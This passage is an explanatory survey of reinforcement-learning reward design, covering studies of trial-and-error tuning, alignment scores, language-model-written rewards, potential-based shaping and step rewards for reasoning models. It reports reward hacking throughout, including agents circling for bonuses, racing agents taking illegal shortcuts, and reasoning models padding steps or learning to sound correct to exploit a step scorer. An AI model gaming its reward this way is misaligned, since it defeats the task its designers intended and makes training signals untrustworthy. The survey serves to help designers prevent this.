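People can do the ranking and indifference checks by hand even for driving, since three trajectories (a success, a crash and a parked car) were enough to find fault with all nine rewards. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't carry out such checks by hand in a domain this complex, and calls for automated ones. This is a fair objection to another of the eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose, which is to look for any unwanted behaviour the reward encourages,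 because nobody can list every behaviour.

### What trial and error does to a reward

Designers usually train an agent, look at what it does, and adjust the reward until they are satisfied. Knox and colleagues received replies about the design process behind eight driving papers, and all eight had used this approach. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92 per cent of the 24 practitioners surveyed had also used it.

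Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design a reward. All had used reinforcement learning in research or had taken a course that covered it in depth, and most were doctoral students. Each had an hour to train an agent for Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and it is hungry whenever it didn't eat on the previous step. On each step, it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 and stays thirsty until it drinks. The evaluation measure is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. Participants chose the learning algorithm, its settings and a reward value for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

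The simplest reward here is 1 whenever the agent is fed and 0 otherwise. Every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97 per cent of participants added hints. Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout the policy that maximised it kept the agent fed for fewer steps than the policy that maximised the simple reward. Twenty-five of the submitted rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners.

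A common cause was scoring each state on its own, which about 83 per cent of participants did. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up. One participant's scores look plausible as a ranking of single moments: 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty.

But the learner maximises the sum of the rewards. Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. Even if the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way to the food, a round trip earns 0.3 for each of the nine steps there, 1 for each of about ten steps of eating, and −1 for each of the nine thirsty steps back, for a total of 3.7. Staying at the water and drinking for the same 28 steps earns 8.4, so the agent does better by never eating. The participant could have found this by adding up the rewards for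 these two trajectories.

The other problem was overfitting, in which a reward works well with one learner or one choice of settings but worse with others. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward that each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a participant as overfitting if a discarded reward beat the final one by more than 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes under at least one algorithm. Of the 22 participants they could assess, 15 (68 per cent) had overfitted. Under one of the algorithms, a reward that one participant discarded kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode, whereas the reward they submitted kept it fed for 0.2.

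The 68 per cent probably overstates how often overfitting did serious harm. The threshold is only four extra fed steps per episode, and each discarded reward had three chances to pass it. The test also left out the participants' own algorithms, so it can't show whether the final rewards worked better with those algorithms.

The computational experiments in the same paper are stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards for Hungry Thirsty and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores on the evaluation measure. Changing the step size from 0.25 to 0.05 produced a ranking whose correlation with the original was only 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07, although this change can also alter which policy is best. For 107 rewards that participants had written, the rankings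 from different learning algorithms had pairwise correlations between −0.08 and 0.25.

These results come from one small task, but they cast doubt on any comparison that trains every algorithm on a reward tuned for one of them. When such a reward fails with a new algorithm, the designer needs further tests to tell whether the reward or the learner caused the failure. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once as a setting of the learner, much as Sorg does with his two reward functions.

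### Putting a number on the agreement

Comparing two orders by eye gets harder as the list grows. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, reduces the comparison to one number. A person ranks a set of trajectories, or mixtures of them, and the designer ranks the same set by average return under the reward. The coefficient is a standard measure of rank agreement, Kendall's tau-b:

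$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

*P* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and *Q* is the number they put in opposite orders. *X*<sub>0</sub> counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and *Y*<sub>0</sub> counts pairs that tie only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. In the corridor example, the simplest reward has five pairs in the right order and one tie, so it scores 5/√30, or about 0.91. The colleague's reward has four pairs in the right order and two in the wrong order, so it scores 0.33.

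Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the coefficient. In tasks that never end, a designer can also add hints through potential-based shaping without changing it, as long as the trajectories in each pair have the same starting conditions.

The coefficient gives every disagreement the same weight, however serious it is. In a driving example from the same paper, a successful trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, which a sensible person would not do. The other five pairs are in the right order, so the coefficient is 0.67, even though the one disagreement makes a 10 per cent risk of crashing acceptable. A designer should therefore look at the individual disagreements as well as the score.

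Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose repeatedly between two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Participants picked the reward that trained the better agent 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient, 93 per cent with it, and 95 per cent with the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings. Their average workload rating, on a seven-point scale, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and to 1.83 with the chart as well. The set-up favoured the coefficient because the "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories came from the task's own evaluation measure and so contained no human error. The researchers also didn't count the time a real expert would need to produce the ranking.

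*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Everyone saw an expert's preferences between pairs of trajectories and the returns under their current weights, and six people also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards touched down on the landing pad in 63 per cent of attempts, against 20 per cent for the other five. The groups are very small, and the mean for the group of five has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which implies that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did.

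Participants who saw the coefficient reported a 30 per cent lower workload than the others, but they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50. The paper therefore also trains reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient directly. In three simulated tasks, these models matched or outperformed models trained with the usual method for learning from preferences.

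The number of comparisons the coefficient needs probably varies by task. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories agreed closely with scores from 1,200. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used the coefficient to screen rewards for a racing game and found that it predicted which agents would do better only after about 100 comparisons. Twelve fully ranked trajectories contain 66 comparisons, so the two findings are closer than they look. Ma and colleagues collected at most 40 comparisons in any one run, so their screening probably did little to identify better rewards.

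### Rewards written by language models

A language model wrote the racing rewards. Such a model can write a reward function as code from a description of the task and the simulator's variables. Many systems build on Eureka, in which the model writes several rewards, a learner trains an agent on each, a separate measure scores the agents, and the model revises the best reward. This automates trial and error, so the result depends heavily on the separate measure.

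A single attempt at writing a reward can go badly wrong. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, write rewards for grid puzzles, and measured the agents' success separately. In a puzzle where the agent must fetch a key to unlock a door, the model's first attempts raised the average success rate from 2.3 to 58.3 per cent. The standard deviation was 47 points, because some rewards worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. In a puzzle with lava, the first attempts lowered success from 64.4 to 38.2 per cent. One reward for the key-and-door puzzle gave the agent 0.02 for every forward step. The agent walked in circles, much like the one in a well-known boat-racing game that kept circling to collect bonuses, and succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time.

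Wang and colleagues then gave the model the results of a short training run, a diagnosis and a list of common faults, and asked it to revise its reward. Success in the key-and-door puzzle rose to 97.6 per cent, close to the 100 per cent achieved with a human-written reward. Much of the improvement seems to have come from the list, since revisions without the diagnosis still reached 87.6 per cent. In a further test with three models and two puzzles, the models also had the list, along with full documentation, for their first attempts. Revision then had no statistically reliable advantage in any of the six comparisons.

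Longer searches can do better. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) let a language-model agent try up to 128 candidate rewards per task and consult all its earlier results before writing more. On ten simulated tasks for a pair of robot hands, its best rewards led to an average success rate of 0.918, compared with 0.792 for Eureka with the same budget and 0.014 for training on the success signal alone. However, the search picked the best-scoring reward for each task using only one learner and one group of settings, and Booth and colleagues' results suggest that these rewards may do much worse with another learner.

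A reward can also score well because the success measure is too loose. In one *RDA* test, a humanoid robot had to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target, but the benchmark's measure checked only whether the package arrived. Under Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package. *RDA* adds a model that checks videos of the agent against each part of the instruction, and with the resulting reward the robot pushed the package as asked. On the wider set of tasks, another language model judged how well the behaviour matched the instructions, so those scores depend on its judgement.

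Ma and colleagues used a stricter measure for their racing agents, which had to win while showing good sportsmanship. Each agent started last in a four-lap race against 19 opponents, and its score was its finishing place. An agent that spent too long touching other cars or driving off the track was scored as finishing last. The off-track limit was necessary because some agents had gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts.

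When a person commented on the best agent after each round of training, all ten runs produced an agent that stayed within the limits. Three of these agents finished higher on average than GT Sophy, a champion-level agent trained with a reward that experts had refined over a long period. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of the ten runs produced an agent that stayed within the limits.

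Language models can write the success check too. In *SEES* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote programs that decide whether a simulated robot has completed a task, and the learner received a reward when the check held for three consecutive steps. The programs' agreement scores with the benchmark's official checks ranged from 96 to 98 per cent on 900 recorded attempts at 18 tasks. But the attempts came from an existing robot policy that had not trained on the generated checks. A learner that does train on them can find and exploit the remaining errors, so the designer should repeat the comparison on attempts by the trained agent.

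## Add intermediate rewards without changing the task

A reward can rank whole trips correctly and still arrive too late for the agent to learn from it. Designers then often add an intermediate reward, which the agent receives before it finishes the task. The agent can easily end up earning more from this bonus than from finishing the task. A theorem from 1999 describes a form of bonus that avoids this problem, under conditions that are easy to miss.

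### A checkpoint worth more than a delivery

Suppose the hospital robot works in a longer corridor, where it rarely reaches the hatch by chance. A delivery is worth 1 and γ is 0.99. The designer marks a checkpoint five steps before the hatch and pays 0.05 every time the robot enters it. One-twentieth of a delivery seems a modest hint. But the robot can step back off the checkpoint and on again, and so collect 0.05 every two steps. Counted from the first time it enters, this is worth

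$$0.05\,(1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots) = \frac{0.05}{1 - 0.9801} \approx 2.51$$

Going straight on to the hatch is worth 0.05 + 0.99⁵, or about 1.00. The best policy is now to circle forever and deliver nothing.

A bonus below about 0.019 would be safe in this corridor. The original bonus of 0.05 would also be safe if γ were 0.9, because circling would then be worth only 0.26 and delivering 0.64. A designer who tests the bonus at γ = 0.9 and later raises γ to 0.99 will therefore make circling worth more than delivering.

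The best-known case is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers trained an agent on the score, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

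Randløv and Alstrøm had met the same problem in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Klassen (2016) gives a numerical example of this mistake in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. Adding a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction makes the reward 2 for a step forward and −1 for a step back. The agent therefore gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and by repeating this it can eventually collect more than the reward for reaching the goal.

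### Bonuses that cancel

The bicycle agent earned something for making progress and paid nothing for losing it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, analysed a kind of bonus that does both. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is typically higher in more promising states. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives the usual reward plus

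$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping. Adding *F* to the reward provably leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, for any potential and any dynamics.

The proof rests on adding up the bonuses along a trajectory. Over three steps, with discounting, they come to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

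In the discounted sum of the bonuses, the potential of each intermediate state appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms have the same discount, so they cancel. After *N* steps, only γ<sup>N</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>N</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>) remains. In a task that never ends, γ<sup>N</sup> shrinks towards zero, so the first term vanishes if the potentials are bounded. The bonuses then add up to −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>), no matter what the agent does.

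Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore shifts by the same amount, and a constant shift can't change which policy is best. It also preserves the order of all the others, so a policy that was nearly optimal before is still nearly optimal, by the same margin. The argument works from any state, including one the agent reaches halfway through, which gives the corresponding result for Q-values:

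$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Here *Q′* is the value under the shaped reward. The shift depends only on the state, so the difference in value between any two actions in a state stays the same.

The designer can now correct the checkpoint reward. She assigns a potential of 0.05 to the checkpoint and all the squares between it and the hatch, and 0 to everything else, including the hatch. Entering the checkpoint then adds 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 to the reward. Stepping back off subtracts 0.05 one step later, which is also 0.0495 after discounting, so a round trip adds nothing. Waiting beyond the checkpoint doesn't help either, because each step there subtracts 0.0005, and these penalties eventually cancel the whole bonus. A robot that delivers loses the rest of the bonus when it enters the hatch. Measured from the same moment as before, delivering is worth 0.95 and circling is worth 0.

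A bonus that is always cancelled later can still help because of when it arrives. The Q-value for entering the checkpoint rises on the robot's first visit, perhaps long before its first delivery, and the robot then heads for the checkpoint more often. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a table-based learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one without them whose starting Q-values are higher by Φ(*s*). The two also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as the corridor robot does. For such a learner, the purist's option of putting hints in the starting Q-values has the same effect as adding these bonuses to the reward.

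The most helpful potential would be the value of each state under the best policy. Every state's best value under the shaped reward would then be zero, and the agent would only have to look one step ahead to find the best action. The designer doesn't know these values, but a rough estimate may be enough. Klassen describes a grid from the 1999 experiments in which each step gives a reward of −1 and the agent moves as intended 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise in a random direction. A reasonable potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is −22.5 at eighteen steps from the goal. If the agent has to pick up four flags in order before reaching the goal, the designer can base the estimate on how many of the five stages remain.

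The cancellation also works separately for each number in a vector reward, a setting that Mannion, Devlin and colleagues study in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Shaping still shifts the returns, though, so any utility threshold on a shaped objective has to shift with them. This matters in Space Traders, where the redesigned reward is a form of shaping.

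### Other bonuses can be safe, but not everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a bonus can't be written as a difference of potentials, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy optimal. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential-based shaping is therefore the only change guaranteed to be safe when the designer knows nothing about the dynamics or the original reward. Other bonuses may still be harmless in particular environments.

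A bonus of 0.01 for every visit to a checkpoint isn't potential-based, because the robot loses nothing when it leaves. If the hatch is five steps away, delivering is worth 0.96 and circling 0.50, so the robot should still deliver. If the hatch is 80 steps away, delivering is worth only 0.46, so the robot should circle. The designer can rely on this bonus only if she knows how far away the hatch is.

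Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes are safe when the dynamics are known. A new reward *R*<sub>2</sub> has the same optimal policies as the old one if there is a function Ψ of the state for which

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

holds for every state and action, with equality for the actions that were optimal under the old reward and for no others. Ψ is the best achievable value under the new reward, and the designer can choose it freely. She then has to set rewards so that the right actions attain it and all others fall short. This allows far more rewards than potentials do, but she needs to know the optimal actions to check the condition. Potentials are useful precisely because she can get them wrong without changing the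 task.

### The end of an episode

In a task that ends, the leftover term γ<sup>N</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>N</sub>) remains, and it depends on where the agent stopped and how long it took, both of which depend on the policy. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If each is one step away from a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent then chooses the ending with a reward of 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

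Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. An earlier proposal was to give no bonus on the last step, but the total bonus then depends on the potential of the second-to-last state instead of the last. In the corridor, the robot appears to be penalized for delivering when the hatch has zero potential. Designers should keep this penalty because it cancels bonuses the robot received earlier. The stairwell also needs a potential of zero.

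A nonzero potential in the final state is harmless in one case, when every policy ends in that state and γ is 1, because the leftover term is then the same for every policy. This is why Klassen's bicycle example can give the goal a potential of 9 without changing the best route. With γ below 1, the same potential would reward finishing early.

Time limits are easier to overlook. Designers often stop a training episode after a fixed number of steps, and the robot's state at that point counts as an ending. If that state has a high potential, the robot can gain extra reward by being there when time runs out. Grześ's rule is to set the potential of each episode's last state to zero, though the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

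This rule suits a learner that treats the value of the cut-off state as zero. Some learners instead treat a time limit as an interruption and add their estimate of the reward the robot would have received afterwards. That estimate is already lower by the state's potential, as the formula for *Q′* shows. Setting the potential to zero as well would penalize the robot twice, so the designer needs to know which kind of learner she is using.

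### Potentials that depend on actions

To recommend actions rather than states, designers sometimes give each state–action pair its own potential Φ(*s*, *a*). This subtracts a different amount from each action's Q-value, which can change which action looks best. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0.8, and the designer correctly recommends the first by giving it a potential of 0.5 and the second 0. Under the shaped reward they are worth 0.5 and 0.8, so the agent picks the second. To avoid this, the agent has to add each action's potential back before comparing them.

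Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that a method published in 2015 got this correction wrong. The method learns an action-dependent potential from an expert's advice while the agent trains. Its inventors thought the agent needed no correction if all the potentials started at zero, but the Q-values shift by the current potential, not the starting one.

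Behboudian and colleagues tested the method on a grid of four squares, with a reward of 1 at the goal and an expert who recommended moving away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest route, even with much more exploration. With the right correction, it did. But when the expert gave good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potential kept changing, so the correction no longer matched the bonuses the agent had received earlier.

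They propose leaving the reward unchanged and letting the advice influence only the agent's choice of action, with a weight that falls to zero during training. This worked with both good and bad advice, but they tuned how fast the weight fell separately for each. The best setting removed the bad advice after five episodes and the good advice after 50. A designer who doesn't know how good her advice is can't tune the speed this way in advance.

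### Potentials that change during training

A potential may depend only on the state and still change as the agent learns, for example because the designer derives it from the agent's own value estimates. The cancellation survives if each bonus uses the potential that is current when the agent leaves one state and the one that is current when it arrives in the next:

$$F_k(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

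Devlin and Kudenko proved this in 2012. The potential added when the agent enters a state is subtracted when it leaves a step later, so the two cancel. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains how far the result extends. If the potential follows a fixed timetable, the guarantee holds because time can be treated as part of the state. If the potential depends on the learner's own estimates or stored data, the guarantee applies to a much larger process that includes the learner, and doesn't automatically carry over to the original task.

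Replay, the common technique of storing past steps and training on them repeatedly, can bring back circling if the potential changes during training. Suppose the checkpoint's potential was 0.05 when the robot stored its steps and is now 0.20. If the program uses the new potential for arrivals but the old one for departures, entering the checkpoint adds 0.198 to the reward and leaving it subtracts only 0.05, so a round trip again earns a net reward.

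Recomputing both potentials avoids this, as does storing both with the original step. Bahrpeyma points out that neither method gives the learner a steady target, because recomputing bonuses changes the shaped task at every update and storing them means each training batch mixes bonuses from different times. One compromise is to hold the potential fixed for a while and empty the store before each change, but this wastes data. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing these options.

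### Paying an agent to explore

Many agents receive a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, and the bonus shrinks as those states become familiar. These curiosity bonuses aren't differences of potentials, and they can distract an agent from its task. If part of the environment keeps changing at random, like a television showing static, it never becomes familiar, and the agent may stay there to keep collecting the bonus.

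One way to make such a bonus safe is to subtract the total at the end of the episode. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried this in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare, and the agent never scored. The final penalty has to grow with episode length to offset discounting, and the game's episodes are long. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires a penalty of about 23,000 on the last step.

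Taking each bonus back after a short delay worked better, but the agent still scored less than one that kept its bonuses. Fading the bonus to zero by the middle of training worked well at first, but as the bonus approached zero, the score fell quickly and never recovered. All three methods preserve the best policy in theory, but in this game they all made learning worse.

Forbes and colleagues instead correct the bonus only when it would change how an action ranks against the current policy. Their learner keeps separate value estimates for the game's points and for the bonuses. If an action is worse than the current policy on points alone but at least as good with bonuses included, the method lowers the action's bonus just enough to keep it worse. Suppose the current policy is worth 5 in points and 6 with bonuses, while jumping left is worth 4 in points and 7 with bonuses. The method takes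 slightly more than 1 off the bonus for jumping left. If an action is at least as good on points but worse with bonuses included, the method raises its bonus.

This correction allows the total bonus to depend on what the agent does, which potential-based shaping rules out. Forbes and colleagues prove that it still preserves the optimal policies, as long as the learner doesn't settle on a policy when changing a single action would clearly improve it. The proof also assumes accurate value estimates, which a learner doesn't have early on. The most successful version therefore applied no correction at first and phased it in. Over 20 runs, it scored significantly higher than the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038). This result is encouraging, but it comes from one game, and the margin of significance is fairly narrow.

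### Reusing a shaped reward elsewhere

Potential-based shaping is safe under any dynamics only if the program computes the bonus from the state the agent reaches. Designers sometimes store the shaped reward as a table of states and actions instead. In the dry corridor, movement is predictable, so "forward" on the square before the checkpoint always earned 0.0495, and the table can list that number.

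Suppose the hospital closes a fire door at the checkpoint, and the robot has to take a side passage. Pushing against the door leaves the robot where it is, but the table still gives a reward of 0.0495 for "forward". Pushing forever is worth 4.95, about as much as five deliveries. A program that checked the robot's position would give no reward for pushing.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify this problem in rewards inferred from an expert's demonstrations. A designer can't tell from the expert's behaviour whether an inferred reward contains shaping, because shaping doesn't change the best policy in that environment. Their method learns the task reward and the shaping term separately, so a designer can reuse the task reward alone in a new environment.

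Checking the next state isn't enough if the designer learned the whole reward from data. Suppose a floor is so wet that the robot slips on half its steps, and the learned reward adds an extra 1 when it slips and subtracts 1 when it doesn't. These errors average out to zero, so the values of all actions are correct. On a dry floor the robot doesn't slip, so the same reward subtracts 1 for every step forward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any state and action whose dynamics have changed, a reward that was perfectly adequate in the old environment may imply any average reward in the new one, so errors of this kind can be arbitrarily bad.

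### The best policy and the learned one

The 1999 theorem compares optimal policies and doesn't guarantee that a given learner will find one, or find it faster. Wiewiora's result implies that a misleading potential has the same effect as misleading initial Q-values. If the designer mistakenly gives the squares near the stairwell the highest potential, the robot will go there first and need many trips to correct its estimates. It will eventually learn the right policy if it keeps exploring and training lasts long enough.

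Even adding a constant to the potential affects learning. Suppose the designer adds 10 to the potential of every square in the corridor but keeps the endings at zero. The order of policies stays the same, but with γ = 0.99, every ordinary step now gives 0.1 less reward and every ending gives 10 less. Until the robot has learned how these changes balance out, it will tend to avoid both the stairwell and the hatch. Subtracting 10 instead draws the robot towards any ending, including the stairwell. Bahrpeyma cites 2025 experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential measurably changed how well agents with neural networks learned.

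Some work shows that if shaping leaves few decisions between an action and the next informative reward, the time needed to learn can depend on the size of a critical part of the environment instead of the whole. This requires a good potential, and only a test on the original reward can show whether a particular potential is good enough for a particular learner.

### Rewarding a language model's reasoning steps

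A language model solving a mathematics problem may write 30 steps and receive a single reward at the end. If it goes wrong at step 12, a reward for the final answer doesn't show where the error occurred. *TDRM* (2025) describes the usual outcome reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward scores each step, typically with a second model that estimates whether the step is valid.

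*TDRM* notes that outcome rewards have improved reasoning in mathematics, programming and theorem proving. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) cites evidence that models which score each step improve reasoning more than models which score only the result, particularly in mathematics. Some of these gains come from using a step scorer to choose among several solutions that a finished model has written, rather than from training. This is a less demanding test of the scorer, because the model writing the solutions hasn't had thousands of rounds of training to raise its scores.

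*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that process rewards are harder to exploit and calls them a direct application of potential-based shaping. Its example uses the fraction of valid steps so far as the potential. This preserves the task if the reward for each step is the change in that fraction and the potential drops to zero when the response ends.

The second condition is easy to forget because resetting the potential at the end takes back the credit the model has earned. Suppose the designer leaves it out, and the model can solve problems in two ways. The first gets 60 per cent of problems right with 50 per cent of its steps valid, and the second gets 50 per cent right with 90 per cent of its steps valid. Ignoring the constant starting potential, the first scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and the second scores 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, so the model learns the second way and gets fewer problems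 right.

Most process rewards don't have this form. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) defines the process return as the plain sum of the step rewards, so the step rewards don't cancel. If each valid step earns 0.1 and a correct answer earns 1, a correct four-step solution scores 1.4, and a wrong one with 15 valid steps scores 1.5. The model can earn more by adding unnecessary valid steps, as the robot did by circling.

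*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another formula, which rewards each step with the logarithm of the probability that it is correct. That logarithm is never positive, so each step lowers the total unless it is certain to be correct, and the formula favours shorter solutions instead. At 95 per cent confidence, each step lowers the total by about 0.05. If a correct answer is worth 1, a ten-step method that succeeds 95 per cent of the time scores 0.44, while a two-step method that succeeds 60 per cent of the time scores 0.50.

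A step scorer that makes mistakes adds another risk. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that it may reward steps that look plausible but aren't valid, so the model learns to sound correct while becoming less reliable. This contradicts the claim that process rewards are harder to exploit. Which is right probably depends on how the final answer is checked. If a program compares the answer with a known one, a wrong answer gets no reward however convincing it sounds, and adding a fallible step scorer introduces a weakness. If another model judges the result, or if the model being trained often reaches right answers by bad reasoning, checking the steps may catch errors that the outcome reward misses.

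Researchers have tried to tie step rewards more closely to results. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) criticises the common practice of judging each step in isolation, which leaves unclear how each step relates to the final answer. One alternative derives step scores from final results, without separate labels for the steps. Another divides a single score for the finished response among its words. If the parts always add up to the original score, padding the response earns no extra reward. Bahrpeyma classes this method as redistribution rather than shaping, because it adds nothing to the reward.

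Designers can also reward steps only when the result is right. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a method for programming tasks, Posterior-GRPO, that makes the process reward conditional on the result of running the code. This removes the reward for good reasoning that ends in failure, but longer solutions can still earn more. With a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0.1 per valid step, a 40-step method that succeeds 40 per cent of the time averages 0.4 × 5 = 2.0, while a four-step method that succeeds 90 per cent of the time averages 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26. Capping the total reward for steps, or averaging it over them, limits the advantage of longer solutions.

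A natural potential for reasoning is the chance that the model will reach the right answer from the text so far. The designer can estimate this chance by letting the model finish the solution several times. A step that raises the chance from 0.4 to 0.7 earns 0.3, and one that lowers it from 0.4 to 0.1 earns -0.3. Padding earns nothing because it doesn't change the chance. The drawbacks are that generating the extra solutions takes a lot of compute and that the potential changes as the model improves.

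Potential-based step rewards can help only if the learner assigns credit to individual steps. DeepSeek's form of GRPO instead compares each response's total reward with the group's average. All the responses in a group start from the same text, so without discounting, a correct potential lowers every total by the same amount. This change cancels out in the comparison, and the model receives the same training signal as with the outcome reward alone.

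A designer can test whether step rewards help by training two copies of a model on the same prompts with the same amount of computing, one with only the outcome reward and the other with step rewards as well. She should measure how often each copy gets the final answer right on new problems, and have someone other than the step scorer check a sample of the reasoning. If the step scores keep rising while the share of correct answers stalls or the outside checker finds more invalid steps, the model is exploiting the scorer.

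## Rescale thresholds when the reward range changes

Intermediate rewards can change every return without changing the best policy. If the designer has written a minimum success rate as a threshold on the old reward scale, that threshold now corresponds to a higher or lower success rate than she intended. The program raises no error, and the agent learns a policy that suits the wrong requirement.

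### How a threshold picks a policy

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, define thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO) for any number of objectives. The designer ranks the objectives by importance and sets a threshold for each one except the last. Any value above a threshold counts as exactly meeting it. To compare two policies, she starts with the most important objective and moves to the next only if they tie. With two objectives and a threshold θ on the first, average returns (*u*₁, *u*₂) beat (*v*₁, *v*₂) if

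$$\min(u_1,\theta) > \min(v_1,\theta), \quad\text{or}\quad \min(u_1,\theta) = \min(v_1,\theta)\ \text{ and }\ u_2 > v_2$$

The hospital's courtyard route has average returns of 0.9 for deliveries and −9 for minutes, and its loading bay route has 0.8 and −3. With a threshold of 0.85, the capped delivery values are 0.85 and 0.8, so the courtyard route ranks higher although it takes six minutes longer. With the same rewards and dynamics but a threshold of 0.75, both delivery values are capped at 0.75, so the loading bay route ranks higher because it takes less time.

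Small errors near a threshold can cause large losses in utility. In an example by Ding and colleagues, two actions have values of (10, 5) and (8.5, 6), and the utility is the second number, minus 100 if the first number misses the threshold. The paper prints the threshold as 0.88, but the example makes sense with 8.8, since both actions would pass 0.88. If the learner overestimates the first value of the second action by 0.5, that action seems to pass, and the agent chooses it, expecting a utility of 6. Its true utility is −94, compared with 5 for the other action. With a single reward, an error of 0.5 in one estimate can't reduce the agent's return by more than 0.5. A threshold on the wrong scale causes the same kind of mistake, but more training won't average the error out.

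### The rule for a new scale

Suppose a new reward turns every return *G* into *aG* + *b*, with *a* positive. Then

$$aG + b \ge a\theta + b \quad\text{exactly when}\quad G \ge \theta$$

so the new threshold has to be *a*θ + *b*. The rule also holds for averages, because the average of *aG* + *b* is *a* times the average of *G*, plus *b*. It therefore works under scalarised expected return (SER). If *a* is negative, as when the designer starts counting failures instead of successes, the minimum becomes a maximum.

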